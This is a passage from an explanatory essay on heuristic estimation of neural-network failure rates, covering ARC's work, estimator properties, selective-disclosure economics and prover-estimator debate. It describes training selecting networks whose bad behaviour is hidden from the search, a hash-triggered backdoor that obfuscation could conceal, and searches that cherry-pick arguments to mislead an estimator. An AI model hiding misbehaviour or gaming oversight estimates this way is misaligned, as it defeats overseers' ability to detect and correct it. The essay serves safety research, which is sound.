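| Original | 10 | 1% | 1% | 8 |
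| Bad behaviour removed | 9 | 0% | 0% | 9 |
| Bad behaviour hidden from the search | 10 | 1% | 0% | 10 |

Training favours the network with the hidden behaviour, because the behaviour increases its reward and is no longer penalised. The network does not have to plan this. Training only has to come across a change that hides the behaviour and keep that change because it raises the score.

Selection lowers the estimate even when bad behaviour brings no reward. Suppose 1,000 versions of a network have the same true rate, and G's estimates are typically off by a factor of about three in either direction. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the lowest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be too low by a factor of about 40. A developer who picks that version gets a network that is no safer than the others, and a much less accurate estimate than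 a random choice would typically give.

The post's author writes that training has optimised a model's parameters "to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us". ARC is therefore willing to use samples to learn about the world but not about the model, and it wants an estimator that stays accurate under adversarial pressure. One defence is to keep retraining the search as the network changes. This works only if the search can learn to find the new structure, and cryptography gives reason to doubt that it always can.

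### Structure that finished weights may not reveal

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same way but its code reveals little about how it works. According to the post, most cryptographers believe that a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible for any program, including one contained in a neural network's weights. By definition, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. So if only one of the original programs has some telling structure, no efficient search can reliably detect that structure after obfuscation, because detecting it would distinguish the two.

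A hidden trigger shows how badly this could affect an estimate. Suppose a network misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input equals a stored value t, and that t is the hash of a long random phrase s. G treats the hash as unrelated to what users type, so it estimates the chance of a match as 2⁻²⁵⁶ per input. If one message in a thousand is exactly s, the true rate of misbehavior is also one in a thousand. The missing argument is one line stating that s hashes to t. Anyone can check that line by computing one hash, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from t.

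The obfuscation argument covers the worst case and does not show that ordinary training produces weights that opaque. But a search that is good enough for ordinary weights may become inadequate once training rewards networks for a low estimate.

ARC's answer is to record structure as training adds it. Whenever the model learned a fact, that fact would also go into the advice given to the estimator. In the post's example, a model has learned something people don't know, that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If the estimator receives that fact too, it can count the damage when it estimates the effects of the model's plans. The author thinks extracting all such facts from a finished model would be infeasible, but extracting them during training is probably possible. In the hash example, anyone who saw s go into the calculation could have written it down.

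This would not cover every case. If an attacker calculated t elsewhere and planted only t in the training data, a complete record of training would contain no trace of s. The tool that recognises new structure is also a search, and it may also miss things. It would have less to find at each step than in a finished network, but training against the estimate would still favour whatever the tool failed to record.

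The plan has no worked example beyond trivial cases. The author, who does not claim to speak for all of ARC, calls many of the ideas about finding and recording structure half-baked and says ARC lacks "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". The author writes that good toy examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag.

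## What an estimator can promise by its own rules

A search may miss structure no matter how long it runs, so anyone who relies on an estimate from G needs to know what G's rules guarantee. Some guarantees hold for every set of arguments, just as a proof checker is sound for every string. Others hold only on average, and they fail if someone chooses the quantity or the arguments based on the answer.

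### Guarantees for every set of arguments

G is a program with fixed rules, so anyone with the definition of Y and the list of arguments can rerun it and get the same number. Rerunning G would expose a developer who reported a failure rate of 0.1% when G had returned 1%, but not one who ran G on ten sets of arguments and published only the set with the lowest estimate, because that estimate is reproducible too.

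G can also check the calculations inside an argument. Christiano and colleagues (2024) suggest that an argument could establish that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 by showing that 10.049875² is less than 101 and 10.049876² is more. G can confirm this with two multiplications. If a search produced an argument that the digit was 9, the argument would fail the check. The check rules out invented evidence, but it doesn't stop the search from leaving out true calculations.

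Because order and repetition make no difference, a search gains nothing by submitting an argument twice or submitting it last. In sparse covariance propagation, for example, a covariance that appears on two lists counts once. But the rule covers only exact repeats. If two different arguments rest partly on the same fact, G has to compute how much they overlap, which can be very hard.

Linearity stops an estimate from depending on how someone divides up a quantity. If G estimates a network's failure rate at 1%, it must estimate the success rate at 99% given the same arguments. Christiano and colleagues describe a deliberately bad estimator that breaks this rule by returning the midpoint between the best proven bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. The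 midpoint estimator gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2, which linearity forbids. Estimates can still be wrong when they add up correctly. If the true failure rate is 10%, estimates of 1% for failure and 99% for success are both off by nine points.

Respect for proofs is the property closest to a proof checker's guarantee. Once G has an argument that proves Y ≥ 0, no other argument can push its estimate of Y below 0. Combined with linearity, this means G must give two quantities the same estimate once it has a proof that they are equal. The protection begins only when the search finds the proof, and the estimate can still move anywhere within the proven bound.

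The cherry-picked estimate for the sum of 10,000 signs satisfies all of these rules. Anyone can reproduce the estimate of about 5,000 from the list of positive values. Each value is correct, and their order doesn't matter. The estimates for the separate signs add up to the total, which lies within the proven range of −10,000 to 10,000.

### A square with a negative estimate

It is hard to build one estimator that follows all of these rules. The midpoint estimator respects proofs but is not linear. Cumulant propagation, which the 2022 paper developed from covariance propagation, is linear but does not respect proofs.

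A joint cumulant measures the part of a relation among several variables that smaller groups of them do not account for. For one variable it is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three it is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

In the earlier example of two random bits and their XOR, every covariance is 0, but the three-way cumulant is −1/8. Including this cumulant corrects the estimated probability that all three bits are 1 from 1/8 to 0. Cumulant propagation can track groups of any size but, like sparse covariance propagation, it uses 0 for every group that its arguments leave out.

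That default produced the earlier estimate of −1.2 for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)², where two covariances of 0.9 were listed and the third was missing. A square cannot be negative, so the estimator violates a bound with a one-line proof. The error grows with the number of variables. For a chain of m variables, each with variance 1, where the only listed covariances are 0.9 between neighbours, the estimated variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − ... is 1.8 − 0.8m, which is −2.2 for five variables and −78.2 for a hundred.

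Rounding negative estimates up to 0, which the paper rejects, would also break linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms would still add up to −1.2. The estimator could instead leave out the covariances that make the estimate negative, but Christiano and colleagues object that it might then have to leave out nearly everything. A better default for a chain multiplies the earlier guess of 0.9 × 0.9 by another 0.9 for each further step. This raises the five-variable estimate to about +1.06 and is fast to calculate.

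No comparable default is available for some larger cumulants. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. Setting the sixth cumulant to 0 as well gives an estimate of 1,515 for the average of X⁶. But the average of X⁴ is 103, so by a standard inequality the average of X⁶ must be at least 103², or 10,609. As a result, the estimate for the square (100X − X³)² is −9,085. The paper gives −8,485 because it takes the average of X⁴ as 100. The better default for chains comes from the most random distribution that fits the known values, and no such distribution exists here.

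### Does any estimator meet all six requirements?

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, described an estimator that is linear and respects proofs. It estimates how often a boolean circuit outputs 1.

The thesis defines both properties exactly for circuits. Linearity means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of the estimates with a chosen input fixed at 0 and with it fixed at 1. Applying this to every input in turn makes the estimate for an n-input circuit the average of the estimates for all 2ⁿ ways of fixing its inputs. Respect for proofs means that an efficient program can turn any proof of an inequality between circuits' probabilities into an argument, and that G's estimates satisfy the same inequality whenever G has that argument.

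The estimator lists every constraint that these two properties impose on its outputs, then uses linear programming to find numbers that satisfy them. Christiano and colleagues report that it has many drawbacks, including that uninformative arguments change its estimates. A search rewarded for low estimates could presumably add such arguments until the estimate fell.

| Estimator | Linear? | Respects proofs? | A known fault |
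|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of proven bounds | No | Yes | Estimates of the parts do not add up to the whole |
| Cumulant propagation | Yes | No | Negative estimates for squares |
| Linear programming, for circuits | Yes | Yes | Irrelevant arguments change the estimate |

In October 2024, Christiano and colleagues still described finding a reasonable estimator as an important and difficult open problem. They considered linearity and respect for proofs too weak to single out a reasonable one. A claim that an estimator meets all six requirements would be hard to judge because some are only informal.

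### An argument that no other argument can overturn

An estimator with all six properties could still change its estimate with every new argument. The 2022 paper's strongest target, the test for spurious arguments described earlier, would prevent this. It requires an argument π that keeps G's estimate close to an informal estimate μ, whatever other arguments G receives.

With such an argument, the estimate of Y would not depend on where the argument came from. Even if a learned search supplied π and an adversary added anything else, the estimate would still be approximately μ. How the search was trained and when it stopped would not matter, just as they don't matter for an accepted proof.

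It is hard to confirm that π has this property. A single run of G shows that π alone gives an estimate of μ, but not what G would return if π came with arguments that nobody has thought of yet. Ruling all of those out is as hard as proving the estimate. To see why, let Y be a finite quantity, such as the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, and let G respect proofs.

1. Suppose someone proves that the estimate stays within ε of μ for every set of arguments that contains π.
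2. A complete count would prove that Y has some exact value v. No computer could carry out the count, but the proof exists as a mathematical object.
3. Because G respects proofs, some argument π* fixes the estimate at v, whatever other arguments come with it.
4. Given both π and π*, the estimate must equal v and must also lie within ε of μ. Therefore v is within ε of μ.

So a proof that π is stable is also a proof that Y is within ε of μ. People use heuristic arguments for quantities like Y because they can't find such proofs.

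A weaker target would cover only arguments short enough for someone to find and for a computer to process. Then π* would not count, and π could be stable even if μ were wrong. But confirming that π is stable in this weaker sense would still require showing that no such argument changes the estimate. For SHA-256, the evidence is that cryptographers have looked for weaknesses and found none, which is good evidence but depends on how well people have searched.

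Christiano and colleagues therefore propose to test estimators on examples, each consisting of a quantity, an informal argument and the estimate that the argument supports. Since a designer could build the known answers into G, they planned to keep a large set of examples private. Examples should be easy to find. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. An estimator that passed the test would not have been misled by the arguments the testers tried, but a trained search might find arguments that do mislead it.

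### A true statement can always recover

The 2022 paper also describes a much weaker condition, which concerns statements and their probabilities. Imagine that critics of a statement φ present any arguments they like, and its supporters then reply with as many further arguments as they like. The statement is heuristically plausible if the supporters can always bring its probability back above some fixed positive level. In symbols,

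inf sup G(φ | π₁, ..., πₘ) > 0,

where "inf" is the lowest value that the critics can force with the first arguments and "sup" is the highest that the supporters can then reach by adding the rest. Christiano and colleagues call G sound if every true statement is plausible in this sense.

The parity argument for prime pairs (x, x + 1) and the identity for cubes were replies of this kind. Each prevented G from assigning a probability of 0 to a true statement, as its first estimate would have done.

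Soundness guarantees that an argument correcting a wrong estimate exists, but not that anyone will find it soon. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. One explanation is that the square of any odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so if primes and their powers taken together split evenly between the two remainders, the primes alone must leave a remainder of 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues believe that many decades passed before anyone recognised this argument.

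Some poor estimators are sound for trivial reasons. An estimator that always agrees with the longest argument is sound, because the supporters only have to write more than the critics did. An estimator that never gives a statement a probability of 0 without a valid disproof is also sound. The guaranteed probability can also be tiny. According to the paper, some true statements of k bits will probably receive only about 2⁻ᵏ. A further version takes the length of the rescuing argument into account. Proving that any interesting estimator is sound may be impossible, because the proof would have to rule out enormous coincidences.

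A more useful guarantee would reverse the order and let the critics reply last. Supporters of a true statement could then present arguments that keep its estimate above zero whatever the critics add, which requires sup inf G(φ | π₁, ..., πₘ) > 0. The series with random signs and s = 2/3 shows that no reasonable estimator can satisfy this condition.

Let φ be the statement that the series has a positive total, and suppose that φ is true. Whatever terms the supporters show, the critics can add enough negative ones to push the probability towards 0, as in the swings between proven bounds. If the supporters reply last instead, they can push it towards 1. The same would happen if φ were false, so the estimate depends on which side replies last, not on whether φ is true. The strong target in the last section also lets the critics reply last, so it cannot hold for quantities like this series.

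### Why more information helps on average

Even a good estimator can get worse after a true argument, but there is a standard result in probability about what happens on average. Suppose someone is unsure of Y and uses the true conditional expectation m, which is the average of Y over all the possibilities that their information allows, weighted by probability. A new argument then changes their estimate to M. The original error Y − m equals (Y − M) + (M − m). Squaring and averaging gives

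E[(Y − m)²] = E[(Y − M)²] + E[(M − m)²] + 2E[(Y − M)(M − m)].

The last term is 0. Once the argument is known, M − m is a fixed number, and Y − M averages 0 because M is the average of Y given the argument. Therefore

E[(Y − M)²] = E[(Y − m)²] − E[(M − m)²].

The revised estimate M averages to m over everything the argument might have shown, so its variance is E[(M − m)²]. The expected squared error falls by that amount. In the three-sign sum, learning one sign lowers the expected squared error from 3 to 2.

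An estimator for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120 can treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Each digit then has a variance of 8.25, so the default estimate of 90 has an expected squared error of 20 × 8.25 = 165, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13. The actual error is 12. Calculating one digit reduces the expected squared error by 8.25, to 156.75.

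This result holds only if nobody chooses the argument for what it shows. The choice may depend on digits G has already received, but not on digits it has not yet received. Suppose that a search calculates all twenty digits and shows G only the highest, which is a 9 about 88% of the time. When it is a 9, G adds the default value of 4.5 for each of the other nineteen digits and returns 94.5, but the average total in these cases is only about 91.4. G's estimate is then no longer the average of Y given what has happened, so the last term of the derivation does not vanish. Over all cases, the expected squared error rises from 165 to about 181, so G would do better with no argument.

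### Errors that G cannot predict

G is not a true conditional expectation. Y has one fixed value, and no agreed probability distribution lies behind G's estimates. The 2024 paper looks for rules that would make G behave like a conditional expectation anyway. It starts from the informal principle of unpredictable errors, which says that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If G could tell that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised it. In the simplest case, G's estimate of its own error should be zero:

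G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

Christiano and colleagues state two stronger versions. The first, iterated estimation, requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever the set of arguments Π contains the smaller set Π′. In the digit example, G's estimate after the digit for √101 is 90.5. If G must then estimate what its own output will be after the digit for √102, it should return 90.5 again. The output will actually be 90, because that digit is a 4, but nothing G has received so far indicates a fall.

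Error orthogonality requires that G's errors also be unrelated to its estimates of other quantities:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π contains both Π₁ and Π₂. If this failed, adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve it. The condition on the sets matters. Let X be the digit for √101, let Π and Π₁ be empty, and let Π₂ contain the proof that the digit is 5. The outer G then has information that the inner estimates lacked. It puts the error at 90.5 − 90 = 0.5 and multiplies it by the default estimate of 4.5, which gives 2.25 instead of 0.

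A designer could satisfy iterated estimation with a trick: G could detect any request to estimate its own output and return its current estimate of Y, without becoming any better at estimating Y. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether linearity and respect for proofs would prevent such tricks. The two conditions are also awkward for a designer to work with, because even their simplest consequences involve G's own code.

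They also wouldn't prevent cherry-picking. With the 10,000 signs, G's estimate of the next sign is 0, so its estimate of its own next output equals its current output. A search that shows G only positive signs raises the output by 1 with each sign. Iterated estimation allows this because it doesn't restrict how a search picks the arguments.

### Accuracy over a distribution

To avoid having G estimate its own output, Christiano and colleagues next tried measuring errors over a known distribution D of quantities. They call an estimator f accurate with respect to a predictor X if

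E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0,

where the average is over quantities Y drawn from D. The predictor is some other number that a program can calculate from the definition of Y. If X is always 1, the condition says that the errors average zero. If X is f itself, the estimator is self-accurate, which means that multiplying all its estimates by a constant would not reduce the expected squared error. In general, f is accurate with respect to X exactly when adding a multiple of X cannot reduce that error.

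In the paper's example, Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator f = 3c₂ has an error of 2c₁, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with f. But f is not accurate with respect to c₁, because the error times c₁ averages 2 rather than 0. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate would make it exact.

To apply this to G, the paper treats each argument as a program that G runs on any Y drawn from D. G should be accurate with respect to X whenever it has a certain short set of arguments, whatever other arguments it receives. This guarantee doesn't depend on the source of the arguments, but it covers only the average over D. To meet it, G has to merge arguments well, which the paper tests on two problems.

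The first problem is to estimate the average product of n related normal variables from their covariances. An exact formula divides the variables into pairs, multiplies the covariances of the pairs, and adds up the results for every possible pairing. For four variables,

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Cov(Z₁, Z₂)Cov(Z₃, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₃)Cov(Z₂, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₄)Cov(Z₂, Z₃).

Twenty variables have 654,729,075 pairings. An argument might cover only some of them, and a compact formula can cover many at once. For example, multiplying five brackets like the one above, each for a different four variables, covers 243 pairings.

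Christiano and colleagues let the covariances between different variables be independent random numbers. Under that distribution, each partial sum is self-accurate, and its errors average zero. Merging two partial sums is harder because they may share pairings. If each covers two pairings and they share none, G should add them. If they share one, the best linear merge gives each a weight of 2/3, and if they are identical, weights of 1/2 will do. G therefore has to know how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues prove that calculating this number from compact formulas is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They conjecture that no efficient merge, linear or not, would be accurate.

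G could instead estimate the overlap by drawing random pairings from one sum and checking whether the other contains them. The paper proves that this gives an approximately accurate merge with high probability, but the running time depends on how similar the sums are. If two sums each contain exponentially many pairings and differ in only one, sampling can take exponentially long. An adversarial search could submit such near-duplicates.

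The second problem is to estimate the permanent of a square grid of numbers. You find the permanent by picking one number from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for all possible picks. For a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Nobody knows an efficient way to calculate it exactly for large grids, but there are simple estimates.

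| Estimate | What it leaves out | Result for this grid |
|---|---|---|
| Row estimate | The numbers must be in different columns | 10.5 |
| Column estimate | The numbers must be in different rows | 12 |
| Whole-grid estimate | Both restrictions | 12.5 |
| Row × column ÷ whole-grid | Any relation between the two restrictions | 10.08 |

When the entries are independent normal draws, linear regression merges the first three estimates accurately. But it can return a negative permanent for a grid with no negative entries, such as a 3 × 3 grid with a single 1 and eight zeros. The last estimate in the table avoids this fault. It starts from the natural idea of correcting the whole-grid estimate once for rows and once for columns, but its errors do not average to zero over any natural distribution the authors know of. They found no natural way to make an estimate both accurate and consistent with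 the simple proof that a grid with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy cannot adequately replace iterated estimation and error orthogonality. Besides the problems with merging, they objected that the choice of distribution is arbitrary. They still thought that a good estimator should have unpredictable errors in some exact sense, but they had no definition that satisfied them.

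### When an optimiser picks the quantity or the argument

Even a perfectly accurate estimator would be reliable only for quantities drawn at random from D, with no selection afterward. For example, the estimator 3c₂ for Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂ has errors that average zero. But if someone draws 1,000 such quantities and keeps the one with the largest c₁, typically about 3.2, the estimate for that quantity will be about 6.5 too low. Someone who could set c₁ directly could make the error as large as they liked. Training a network to have a low estimated failure rate is also a form of selection, because it searches for a network that scores well. A guarantee about the average over random networks does not apply to the network that training finds.

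Choosing the argument causes a similar error even if Y is a fair draw from D. One argument might calculate 2c₁ and another 3c₂, and an estimate from either alone has an average error of zero. If a search calculates both and passes only the larger to G, G's estimate averages about 1.4, while Y still averages 0. Accuracy requires the set of arguments to be fixed before anyone draws Y, but this search uses Y to choose which argument to send.

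## Allowing for how the arguments were chosen

When a search calculated both 2c₁ and 3c₂ but passed only the larger to G, the estimate was about 1.4 too high on average. Anyone who knew how the search chose could remove this bias by subtracting 1.4. The correction uses a fact about the search but no new fact about c₁ or c₂. Christiano and colleagues point to this remedy for cherry-picking, which treats the choice of arguments as evidence, but they place it outside their framework. In their examples, G changes its estimate of a value only when an argument calculates that value.

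### Ten hidden values

Suppose Y is the sum of ten hidden values, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. An advocate who wants a high estimate can see all ten. Whenever at least three are positive, the advocate picks three of the positive ones at random and proves their values to G. G counts the other seven as 0 and returns +3.

A reader who knows the advocate's rule learns only that at least three of the ten values are positive, which was already very likely. The ten values can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and only 56 of those have fewer than three positive values.

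| Positive values | Number of ways | Sum of the ten values | Ways × sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | −80 |
| 2 | 45 | −6 | −270 |
| Total | 56 | | −360 |

The sums over all 1,024 ways total 0, so the sums over the other 968 total +360. The reader's estimate is therefore 360/968, or about +0.37. In these cases G's typical error is 3.9 and the reader's is 2.8. A default estimate of 0 would have a typical error of 2.9, so G does worse with three true arguments than with none.

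In the remaining 56 cases the advocate shows nothing, and G returns 0. But the reader infers that at most two values are positive and estimates −360/56, or about −6.4, which is a much larger change in the estimate than the three proofs caused.

The correction depends on the details of the rule. Suppose the advocate proves that the second, fifth and ninth values are positive.

| How the advocate chose them | What the reader can infer | Estimate of Y |
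|---|---|---|
| Picked three positions before looking | Nothing about the other seven | +3 |
| Picked three positive values at random | At least three of the ten are positive | +0.37 |
| Went down the list and stopped at the third positive value | The other six values before the ninth are negative | −3 |
| Showed every positive value | The other seven are negative | −4 |

G returns +3 in all four cases because it receives the same three arguments. The last rule also produced the worst distortion in the sum of 10,000 signs. In that example, a reader who knew the rule could have worked out every sign and the exact total.

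In the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues speculate about an argument that shows only that some other argument for a large Y exists. They suggest that an estimator that trusted itself should raise its estimate without seeing the second argument. In the example with ten values, though, an argument that raises the estimate by 3 exists in 968 of the 1,024 cases, so learning that one exists should raise the estimate by only 0.37. Where misleading arguments are plentiful, the estimator would have to give very little weight to the fact that one exists.

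### Evidence that a sender can withhold but not forge

Since around 1980, economists have studied similar problems using models in which a sender can leave evidence out but cannot fake it. A search that supplies arguments to G is similar to such a sender, because G can check an argument's calculations but cannot detect what the search omitted. Their work was about sellers, managers and lobbyists, so applying the results to heuristic estimators is an inference.

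In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what economists now call the unravelling argument. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the seller knows the number and can prove it. Buyers think the five levels are equally likely and pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 3, so sellers with quality 4 or 5 do better by proving it.
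2. Silence now indicates a quality of 1, 2 or 3, so buyers pay 2 and a seller with quality 3 does better by proving it.
3. Silence now indicates 1 or 2, so buyers pay 1.5 and a seller with quality 2 does better by proving it.
4. Only sellers with quality 1 have no reason to speak, so buyers treat silence as proof of the worst.

Sceptical buyers end up knowing the quality of every product, although nobody forced the sellers to reveal it.

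An estimator could be equally conservative by counting every missing sign as −1, which would turn its estimate into a certified lower bound. With three positive values out of ten, it would return 3 − 7 = −4. This is the exact sum if the search showed every positive value. If the search stopped early, the bound is still valid but has the same risk of being too loose to use.

Buyers can be sceptical in the right direction only if they know what the seller wants and what evidence the seller could have. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition can make up for not knowing this. Suppose some informed party would gain by presenting the evidence that corrects a reader's mistake whenever the reader is about to decide wrongly. The reader will then reach the right decision even if they take all the evidence at face value.

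Two advocates who could see all ten values and had unlimited turns would satisfy this condition. One would show every positive value and the other every negative value, and G would return the exact sum. In the debate over 3,000 terms, the condition failed because the limit on turns kept the low advocate from presenting evidence it had that would have corrected the estimate.

### When the evidence may not exist

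The unravelling argument assumes that everyone knows the seller has proof. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye showed that unravelling stops if company managers might have nothing to disclose to investors. The same reasoning works for sellers.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and half of all sellers have proof of it, regardless of quality. Let t be the price that buyers pay when a seller is silent. A seller with proof of a quality below t does better by hiding it. The silent sellers are then the half without proof, whose average quality is 50, and those hiding a quality below t, whose average is t/2. Buyers pay the average over both groups:

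t = (½ × 50 + ½ × t/100 × t/2) / (½ + ½ × t/100).

The solution is t ≈ 41. A seller hiding proof that a product is worth 5 gets 41, and so does an honest seller without proof, whose product is worth 50 on average. Buyers are right on average but cannot tell the two apart.

| Share of sellers with proof | Price after silence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even a 1% chance that a seller has no proof is enough for the worst 9% of products to stay hidden.

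An incomplete search is like a seller who may lack proof. When an argument is missing, the search may have left it out or failed to find it, or the argument may not exist. Suppose that half the time, whatever the ten values are, the advocate runs out of time before finding anything to show. For every 56 silent cases with too few positive values, there are now 1,024 silent cases in which the advocate ran out of time. The sums in those 1,024 cases cancel, and the sums in the other 56 total −360, so the reader's estimate after silence is −360/1,080, or −1/3, compared with −6.4 without the time limit.

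The reader therefore has to know how often the search fails for reasons unrelated to selection, such as running out of time. A reader who overestimates that rate will correct too little for a selective search, while one who underestimates it will mistake ordinary timeouts for signs of selection.

### Modelling a trained search

The advocate followed a rule that fits in one sentence, but a trained search has no written rule for choosing arguments. Its choices come from its weights, and developers know its training reward but not exactly what it learned. To correct for its choices, someone has to estimate what it tends to leave out.

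Suppose a reader sees positive values in the second, fifth and ninth positions and gives equal prior weight to the four rules in the earlier table. This result is about four times as likely under random choice among the positive values as under stopping at the third positive value, and about eight times as likely as under either of the other rules. Weighting the four estimates by these likelihoods gives about −0.31. That figure depends on which rules the reader considered and how likely each seemed beforehand, and for a trained model there is no obvious limit to the possible rules.

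Instead of guessing at rules, a developer could run the search on quantities with known values. If G's estimates were too high by 2.6 on average, the developer could subtract 2.6 from later estimates. This should work as long as the new quantities resemble the test cases and the search stays the same. But if training continues with a reward based on the corrected estimate, the search may learn to choose arguments differently, and the old correction may no longer fit.

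G could perhaps estimate the bias. A trained search is a program, so "this search returns these arguments for Y" is a formal statement, and G could take as input arguments about what the search would have returned for other values of Y. But something has to find those arguments too. The search's network may be as complicated as the network under study, and a search for arguments about it could have its own biases. This is also an inference.

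### Prover-estimator debate

Another approach is to train a second model to respond to the first one's choices. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Bob is a trained model that assigns probabilities to claims, unlike G, which is a fixed program.

They designed the debate to solve a problem with an earlier version, in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims and Bob picks one to challenge. The two repeat this until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which Alice splits a false claim so that neither side can find the flaw. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that x has factors,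 but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one subclaim is false, but identifying it and following the flaw down to a single number would require factoring x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

If Bob picks subclaims at random, and one in ten is false in each of three rounds, he will reach the flaw in only one debate out of a thousand. Brown-Cohen (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, noted that the original framework assumed the honest side could simulate exponentially many steps. The 2024 design removed that assumption but requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge.

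The 2025 protocol changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to give reasonable odds on where it might be.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then lists subclaims that would settle the question.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true.
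4. The protocol draws a set of truth values from Bob's distribution and works out the answer they imply. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities imply a different figure from his old one in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

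For example, suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 90% and Alice says this is too high. She names two subclaims that must both hold. If Bob gives each an independent probability of 90%, his new figures imply 81% for the main claim. Alice's average gain is 0.09 times a weight that grows each round.

Now suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob is certain that exactly one is false, so he gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 90%. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of 0. She could profit only if she knew something about which subclaim was false that Bob's probabilities didn't reflect.

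When two advocates take turns, the side with larger arguments can push G's estimate its way. In this protocol, Alice gains nothing by presenting more evidence or larger items, because she has to predict which way Bob is wrong. Bob can also allow for her choices. In the proof, Alice's strategy is fixed first, and Bob's probabilities have to suit the subclaims she presents. If she tends to present subclaims that look sound but are false, a good Bob lowers their probabilities. He is like the reader who knows the advocate's rule, except that he works out its effect by querying Alice's model.

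### Arguments that depend on every step

Bob's reply to an obfuscated argument can also defeat an honest one. Suppose Alice's claim is true and rests on ten true subclaims, all of which must hold. Bob can give the claim a probability of 0 and say that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Each of his ten probabilities is off by only 10 percentage points, although his probability for the main claim is completely wrong. If Alice's later arguments have the same form, he can spread the remaining error over ten more subclaims in each round.

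Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that honest arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because a 1% chance of being wrong on each can add up to a 10% chance on the conclusion.

Arguments from many pieces of evidence can do better. Suppose the claim is that a majority of studies find that a drug works, and 40 of 60 do. A critic would have to overturn 10 of the 40 to remove the majority. The argument has ρ = 4, so 1% doubt about each study creates at most 4% doubt about the conclusion.

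The protocol fixes ρ in advance and multiplies the rewards by ρ each round, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late can make up for her earlier losses. With ρ = 4 and ten subclaims per round, Bob can gain by lying about an argument that needs every step if all later rounds have the same form, because his error on each subclaim shrinks tenfold per round while the rewards grow only fourfold. Setting ρ = 10 would protect Alice, but over three rounds training would then need on the order of 10³ debates to get a useful signal, no fewer than random guessing would take. With ρ = 4 it would need on the order of 4³ = 64.

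### What the theorem guarantees

For a debate of d rounds, the main theorem makes two promises. The first concerns an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim correctly and whose arguments are ρ-stable. She can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, however powerful. The second covers every possible Alice, including one who deliberately obfuscates. For each of them there is a Bob, not much larger than she is, who holds her average payoff to

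(the share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that a larger Bob can make smaller. An Alice who is always wrong therefore gets at most η. The second promise does not require stability, so the protocol may reject a fragile honest argument but does not reward a dishonest one on average.

"Not much larger" holds only if each round has few subclaims. The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 10⁵⁴ for sixty. The bound would be impractically large if Alice put all 60 drug studies into one round, so she would have to split them into small groups over several rounds.

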